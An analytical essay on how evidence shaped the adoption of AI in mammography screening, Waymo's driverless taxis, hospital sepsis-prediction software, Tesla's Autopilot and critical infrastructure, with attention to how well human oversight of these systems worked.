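The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

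The trial's first analysis covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers presented this only as evidence that detection had not fallen. In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%, and the radiologists' reading work fell by 44% (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). Having two radiologists read about 12% of examinations and one read the rest would produce a cut of that size, since 100 women would then need 112 readings instead of 200.

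The main safety result, the rate of interval cancers, came later. These are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Their rate is the closest measure screening has of failures by people and AI together, although some of these cancers grow after the mammogram and were not missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result met the standard narrowly, because the upper limit was just below 1.20.

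The trial found about 11 fewer interval cancers in the group screened with AI, with roughly 53,000 women in each group. Headlines said that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%, but the trial doesn't establish this, because the results are also compatible with an 18% increase.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, did improve significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5% (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%). It can rise just because screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer turn up later. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The rest of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found at a later stage, or that would never have caused harm. The European panel considers the extra detection a benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive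 and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel is probably right, though cancers that never cause harm are often small too.

The MASAI trial tested radiologists and AI working together. It compared two complete ways of reading, so its results already include the effects of radiologists trusting a low score too much or catching a mistake. There is no need to calculate the combined performance from an estimate of how often radiologists catch mistakes. But because the trial measured only the outcome of the whole process, it's hard to predict what would happen with different software or less experienced radiologists.

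### Routine use in Germany

PRAIM, a German study, was much larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and flagged the most suspicious ones as a safety net. Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and almost the same proportion of women in each group were recalled for more tests.

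Those figures depend on a large statistical correction. The 119 radiologists could choose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it to read the images tagged as normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer initially couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that adjusts for this. Before the adjustment, recalls were clearly higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4 without). After it, they were slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3). Eisemann and colleagues ran many checks that support the correction, but some of the researchers worked for Vara, and a randomised trial wouldn't have needed this correction.

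PRAIM shows more than MASAI about how radiologists and the software correct each other. The safety-net alert appeared in 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had just called normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in images that the software had tagged as normal. When the study was published, nobody knew how many cancers were among the rejected alerts or among images that everyone thought were normal.

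To find those 20 cancers, the radiologists recalled 1,905 women with normal-tagged images, about 95 for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged images, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. This looks like a good argument for removing the radiologist from more than half of the work.

But the radiologists may have found so few cancers partly because of the tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on untagged ones. In the control group, where they couldn't see the tags, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. This is only weak evidence that the tag had an effect, because the numbers are small and the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain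 some of the gap.

The benefit is also uncertain. Of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, and only some of these cases would become dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues need two to three years of follow-up to learn more, but they still called for urgent efforts to spread AI reading.

### Which programmes adopted AI, and which waited?

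Denmark's Capital Region began using AI in breast cancer screening in November 2021, according to Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues' *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (2024). This was almost two years before the first results of the randomised trial MASAI. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, describes two simulations based on past examinations of 114,421 women. These simulations combine the software's scores with readings that radiologists made earlier without AI, so they can't show how a radiologist reacts to a score. The region's evidence on how radiologists and AI work together came from use. Lauritzen and colleagues found that screening with AI detected 17% more cancers than screening before the change, with about a third less reading work.

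Several Swedish regions made plans to introduce AI reading after MASAI's early results but before its final ones. Region Skåne (2024) noted that in 2023 the National Board of Health and Welfare still described AI reading as a possible future development. By May 2025, Skåne, Värmland, Halland, Jämtland and Västernorrland were among the regions planning to introduce it, according to a list by Sjödin (2025). They knew that AI found more cancers and saved work, but the interval-cancer results were still eight months away. According to AI Sweden, the National Board had only just begun to study how it could support the use of AI in screening.

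Kristina Lång, who was corresponding author on MASAI's final paper, also helped to assess the evidence as a member of the expert group for Skåne's own review, HTA syd's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024). Few people could have known the subject better, but Lång wasn't an independent judge of the evidence.

England chose to run another trial, EDITH, which began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will invite almost 700,000 women. The health service will change how it reads mammograms only if the results show that AI is as safe and effective as current practice, according to Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups: standard double reading, AI in place of the second reader, and AI for triage. The researchers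 are looking for at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two additional recalls. They will also record how readers' behaviour varies with their experience and how long they have been working, which is close to the test of oversight described earlier.

MASAI leaves several questions open for England. It tested triage but not the replacement of a reader. It also followed women for two years, whereas English women wait three years between screenings, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow. Software can also perform differently on local equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the English service. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients,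 they had to recalibrate its threshold because the images differed. Most of that study concerns the software alone, and its estimate of how the software would perform with a human reader comes from a simulation.

EDITH will enrol women until November 2028 and then needs about three years to count interval cancers, so its final results can't be ready before late 2031. If AI reading is as good as MASAI suggests, waiting until then will mean that some women who get ordinary double reading have their cancers found later than necessary.

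Ireland is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 its health service was "exploring" AI because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiographers take the X-rays, so software that reads them would do little to ease that shortage.

Staffing seems to be the main reason for wanting AI in screening. ecancer reports that the MASAI researchers thought their results could justify adoption, particularly where health workers are scarce. A trial that found equal safety but no saving in work would probably have interested far fewer programmes. In Sweden, the evidence most likely allowed hospitals to make a change they already had reason to want. In Denmark, the strong evidence came after adoption, and in England the same published results haven't yet been enough to bring about wide use. This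 suggests that good evidence doesn't cause wider use by itself.

### How Waymo expanded

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, avoided much of the problem of assuring a person and an AI working together. In 2013 Google let employees try a car that drove itself on freeways while they supervised. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had shown them putting on make-up and falling asleep. The company dropped the idea and worked on cars that need no driver.

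It then expanded the service in stages, usually starting with staff behind the wheel, then carrying employees, then selected customers and finally the public.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Tests with nobody in the driver's seat near Phoenix, Arizona |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides for the public near Phoenix |
| August 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour |
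| 2024 | Anyone can ride in San Francisco, and later in Los Angeles |
| November 2025 | Freeway rides for the public in three metropolitan areas |

Waymo offered its first public rides before it had much evidence from driverless operation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, reported 6.1 million miles with a trained person ready to take over, but only 65,000 without one. By the 3/*n* rule, 65,000 miles without an injury would support only a claim that injuries occur less than once every 22,000 miles or so, and human drivers have far fewer injuries than that. Waymo had to rely on the supervised miles, simulation and its engineers' judgement, much as Bloomfield and Rushby's bootstrapping would suggest.

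California regulated self-driving cars more strictly than Arizona did. Arizona mainly asked companies for a written statement that their cars met certain conditions, while California required separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying paying passengers. Waymo opened to the public first in Arizona, which fits the idea that demands for evidence slow use, but Phoenix's wide streets and low rainfall may also have contributed.

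### What the crash comparison measures

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, explain the method for an earlier version of the comparison. They counted the crashes that Waymo must report to the federal government and divided by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. For the human rate, they used police records from the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive. They counted crashes regardless of fault, so a Waymo car rear-ended while waiting at a light is included in Waymo's rate.

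The researchers raised the human crash rate, which favours Waymo, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo has to report its own. If the 82% figure relies on the same correction, leaving it out would reduce the figure to about 74%, which is still a large difference. Waymo does the analysis itself, but the crash reports are public and other researchers can check them.

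The comparison is much weaker for deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would average only about three even over 270 million miles. The 2025 comparison also left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet offer driverless rides to the public.

### The people who remain

Waymo's cars can still request help from remote staff. According to Waymo, the staff look through the car's cameras and answer a question, such as whether a road is closed, or suggest a path. They don't steer, and the car can reject the suggestion. The crash figures include any crashes caused by staff mistakes, so they measure the safety of the cars and staff together.

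A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how the human part of a system can limit the whole. Waymo's cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that there weren't enough staff to answer them promptly, and stopped cars blocked the streets. Each request was reasonable, and each answer probably was too.

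The freeway problems of 2026 also involved people outside the car. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets, Fortune reported. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

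California restricted the cars despite the favourable crash record, and this was reasonable. That record is an average over 270 million miles, most of them on city streets, so it is weak evidence of how a car will behave at a police roadblock on a freeway. The restriction also applied only to the part of the service where the evidence was in doubt.

In California, evidence allowed wider use of Waymo's service, because the company needed permits and could lose them. It's less clear that evidence caused the growth. Waymo intended to expand anyway, and passengers may choose it for convenience or because they like riding alone. Wider use also produced evidence, since most of the 270 million miles were driven only because the service had already spread.

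Waymo's case is weak evidence on whether use of collaborative AI depends on assuring the person and the AI together, because Waymo reached a large scale by abandoning the human-AI pairing that was hardest to assure. PRAIM's calculation about mammograms left unread by people also points toward removing people from part of the work. For now, though, EDITH keeps at least one human reader on every image, including those the software rates as unlikely to show cancer.

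## What happened where wide use came before evidence?

American hospitals and drivers widely adopted some kinds of AI before they had the sort of evidence that England's screening trial is collecting. Hundreds of hospitals used sepsis-prediction software before outsiders had properly tested it. Tesla sold about two million cars with Autopilot before the US road safety regulator concluded that the system didn't keep drivers attentive enough. These cases count against the view that buyers or the law hold AI back until the evidence is available.

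### How the Epic sepsis model spread

Hospitals had several reasons to want a system that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treatment depends on recognising it early, which is difficult, and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates.

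Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated the model itself, using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

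The model came as part of Epic's records system, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This probably explains much of its spread. The English hospitals that bought chest-scan software were delayed for months by contracts and old computer systems, but an Epic customer already had a contract and a working connection to the patient data. The alert also went to a doctor or nurse, who remained in charge of treatment.

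Legal classification doesn't seem to have slowed the spread of such software much. The FDA now counts sepsis alerts as devices, but it created a category for sepsis prediction software when it reviewed a product submitted years after Epic released its own.

### What the Michigan study found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The table gives numbers of stays, and some of its figures were calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

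| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

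The most useful measure of a system that works with doctors is how many cases it adds to the ones they find anyway. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the doctors had been slow to treat. If each check took ten minutes, the 6,128 false alarms would have taken more than 1,000 hours of staff time in less than a year, even if each patient was checked only once.

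Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. It disputed the Michigan findings, and Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, agreed that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own definitions. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team excluded scores from after that point. The model could do well on Epic's test partly by using signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, so a figure that seemed to measure the software's accuracy also reflected some of the doctors' work. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a later test in which the model's score fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

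The documented problem is mainly wasted attention. A patient still gets ordinary care when the system gives no alert, though the lack of one may lead a nurse to watch less closely. None of these figures measures how many patients were harmed, if any.

### Did the bad results reduce use?

Michigan had paused the alerts in April 2020, over a year before the study came out, because nurses reported getting too many during the first weeks of COVID-19 (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). The model stayed in use elsewhere. In a 2024 test in two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found it little better than random alerts.

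The criticism seems to have changed Epic's model more than it reduced its use. Epic released a second version in 2022, which addressed some of the criticisms and let each hospital tune the model to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025 and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study.

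Version 2 also spread before Wong and colleagues published its first outside validation across several health systems, in February 2026. The study covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly twice the share for version 1. But that threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

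Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and modelled a rule that mutes a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that advice. The study covered 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts system near Boston. The model's AUC was 0.86 with one score per stay, but it fell to 0.62 when the researchers judged the predictions hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53, close to chance. Under that rule, a false alarm at 8 a.m. can silence a correct warning at 2 p.m., and early false alarms were common in patients who later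 developed sepsis.

Tufts used the version without local tuning, so its figures may be too pessimistic for hospitals that tune the model. The result on muting still matters because muting is a decision about how people use the software, and a hospital could easily make that decision without testing its effects. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

### TREWS and the clinicians who answered

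The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, has much better evidence of benefit. A 2022 study at five hospitals included 6,877 patients who met sepsis criteria. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7% (*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*).

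The study compared patients whose alerts got a prompt response with patients whose alerts didn't, but it didn't randomly assign clinicians to respond promptly. A well-staffed ward may confirm alerts quickly and also do everything else quickly, so some of the lower mortality would then come from the staffing. The adjustment accounts only for differences the researchers measured. Still, an alert can help a patient only through a clinician's response.

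*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, and for 73% within three hours. TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases. If staff responded equally often to true and false alerts, about 60% of all sepsis cases got both an alert and an evaluation within three hours (0.82 × 0.73). Mirugwe cites a hospital system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. At that response rate, the same TREWS software would have led to both an alert and a response in about 11% of sepsis cases.

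Mirugwe thinks a major reason for the difference is that nurses and intensive care doctors helped design TREWS. For example, after feedback from clinicians at one hospital, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. But the two systems also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received from hospitals, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design process.

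Years later, FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's commercial version on 30 April, almost 14 months after receiving the application. In a study of 7,732 hospital encounters, the software flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%. The lower end of the confidence interval was 74.2%, short of the company's preset target of more than 80%. FDA cleared the product anyway, based on its overall performance. Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct, though sepsis was rare among these patients, at about 3%. The evidence included a test of whether users could understand and operate the software, and a plan for monitoring its performance after sale.

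Clearance may now widen use by bringing in extra payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Medical Device Network reported in May 2026 that clearance could help Bayesian qualify for these payments starting in October, though the company was still waiting for a decision. If hospitals buy the product because Medicare pays for it, its use will depend on assurance even if no doctor reads the study.

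### Autopilot and the attentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when necessary. American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so Tesla didn't need prior approval to sell it. Tesla didn't need a California permit for self-driving cars either, because a human driver was legally in charge.

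The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated whether that driver was really paying attention. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), its investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, for example because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

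| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver accidentally switched off the steering but not the cruise control | 111 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this. The time was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 145 metres in five seconds. In 82% of 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

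In these crashes, drivers and the system failed together, even though the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged. A car's log could therefore show a properly supervised trip up to the crash.

NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. The systems NHTSA tested from other makers let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did so much of the driving.

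NHTSA's investigation established that drivers using Autopilot repeatedly failed as a safeguard in situations where an attentive person had time to act. The crash figures can't show how often drivers stop paying attention, because they leave out drivers who brake in time, and they don't show whether people drive more safely with Autopilot than without it. Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. Tesla's published crash rates usually count the same kind of event. NHTSA therefore considered the true crash rate uncertain.

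In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. It listed 20 crashes in the opening document.

The recall changed how the car monitored its driver but left Autopilot available, so it probably did little to reduce use. The driver also remained the main safeguard. Green's objection to human oversight in government applies here too, because the driver's presence made the system lawful to sell without making supervision of it reliable.

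### Power, water and transport

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) see the same order of events in essential services in the United States. In *Load-Bearing*, published on 3 December by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, they write that AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that "adoption is outrunning the ability to safeguard against concomitant risks".

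Pendleton and colleagues draw on a year of research and on earlier experience with digital technology. In the 1990s utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think AI is repeating this pattern with higher stakes. A bad model at a bank may cause an unnecessary fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility may cut off electricity or water. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. As utilities come to depend on AI, AI also depends on them for the power and water its data centres need.

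AI is spreading here for different reasons. Pendleton and colleagues point to hundreds of billions of dollars in expected private investment, and to a political climate in which many Americans dislike regulation and want to secure the country's technological lead. Most organisations in these services buy AI from someone else, so a utility may also get it from its existing suppliers, as hospitals did from Epic.

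How far AI use has spread is hard to tell. Suppose one water company uses AI to forecast demand and leaves the decisions to an operator, while another lets AI open and close valves. Both would answer yes if a survey asked whether they use AI, but only the second could flood a street because of a software error. Useful official figures would have to separate forecasting, advice and control, and count how many sites routinely use each. Buckley's proposed map of AI use in British infrastructure could provide these figures if it recorded what the AI is allowed to do.

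The evidence of harm is also weaker than for Autopilot. Pendleton and colleagues mention several large cloud outages that confirmed a warning they gave in 2024, but those outages show a related problem, the danger of relying on a few cloud companies. The blackout and the dry pipes are hypothetical. The best evidence of a gap between use and safeguards in the energy industry may be Havtil's finding that risk management was weak for AI that offshore companies were already using.

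As a remedy, they propose that federal and state governments and businesses act now to apply established practices for introducing new technology into critical systems. They argue that the current investment boom can cover the cost of making systems more resilient, and that changes will become difficult and extremely expensive once AI is built into the infrastructure.

That argument is plausible, but the paper's internet example suggests that poor safeguards don't necessarily stop adoption. Utilities stayed connected and kept dealing with the attacks. If AI follows the same path, a lack of assurance will mainly lead to higher costs and more failures, while use keeps growing.

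### Was early use worth it?

Defenders of early adoption can reply that waiting also leads to deaths. A mediocre alert may still help some patients, and the data from its use can lead to a better one. Epic's second version is clearly more accurate than its first. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a 2022 meta-analysis, concluded that automated sepsis alerts can reduce deaths and that machine learning systems seemed to add to the benefit.

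RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey uses another Epic model, the Deterioration Index. Its hospitals connected the model's alerts directly to their rapid response teams, and mortality fell by 18%, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026). *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes the result as an association, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. If the effect is real, much of it may come from calling the team automatically when a score is high, instead of relying on someone to notice the score on a screen.

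Sepsis warning systems are widely used, but the evidence that they benefit patients is still thin. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies had looked at what happened to patients in real use. One was a randomised trial at a single hospital in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% of the others, a worthwhile improvement.

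The argument about data is weaker for sepsis alerts than it appears. Michigan needed less than a year of records from one hospital to show that Epic's first model performed badly. Tufts tested the second version in silent mode, where the software calculates scores but doesn't show them to staff. Epic could have arranged silent tests at a few hospitals in different parts of the country before hundreds of others switched the alerts on. A small trial with live alerts could then have measured how staff respond, which silent tests can't do.

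Tesla's Autopilot was involved in thirteen fatal crashes among about two million cars. No pilot study could reliably find crashes that rare, so some of the evidence could come only from wide use. But Tesla could have learned without any fatal crashes whether drivers stop watching the road. Google saw its own employees do that in 2013, with far fewer cars.
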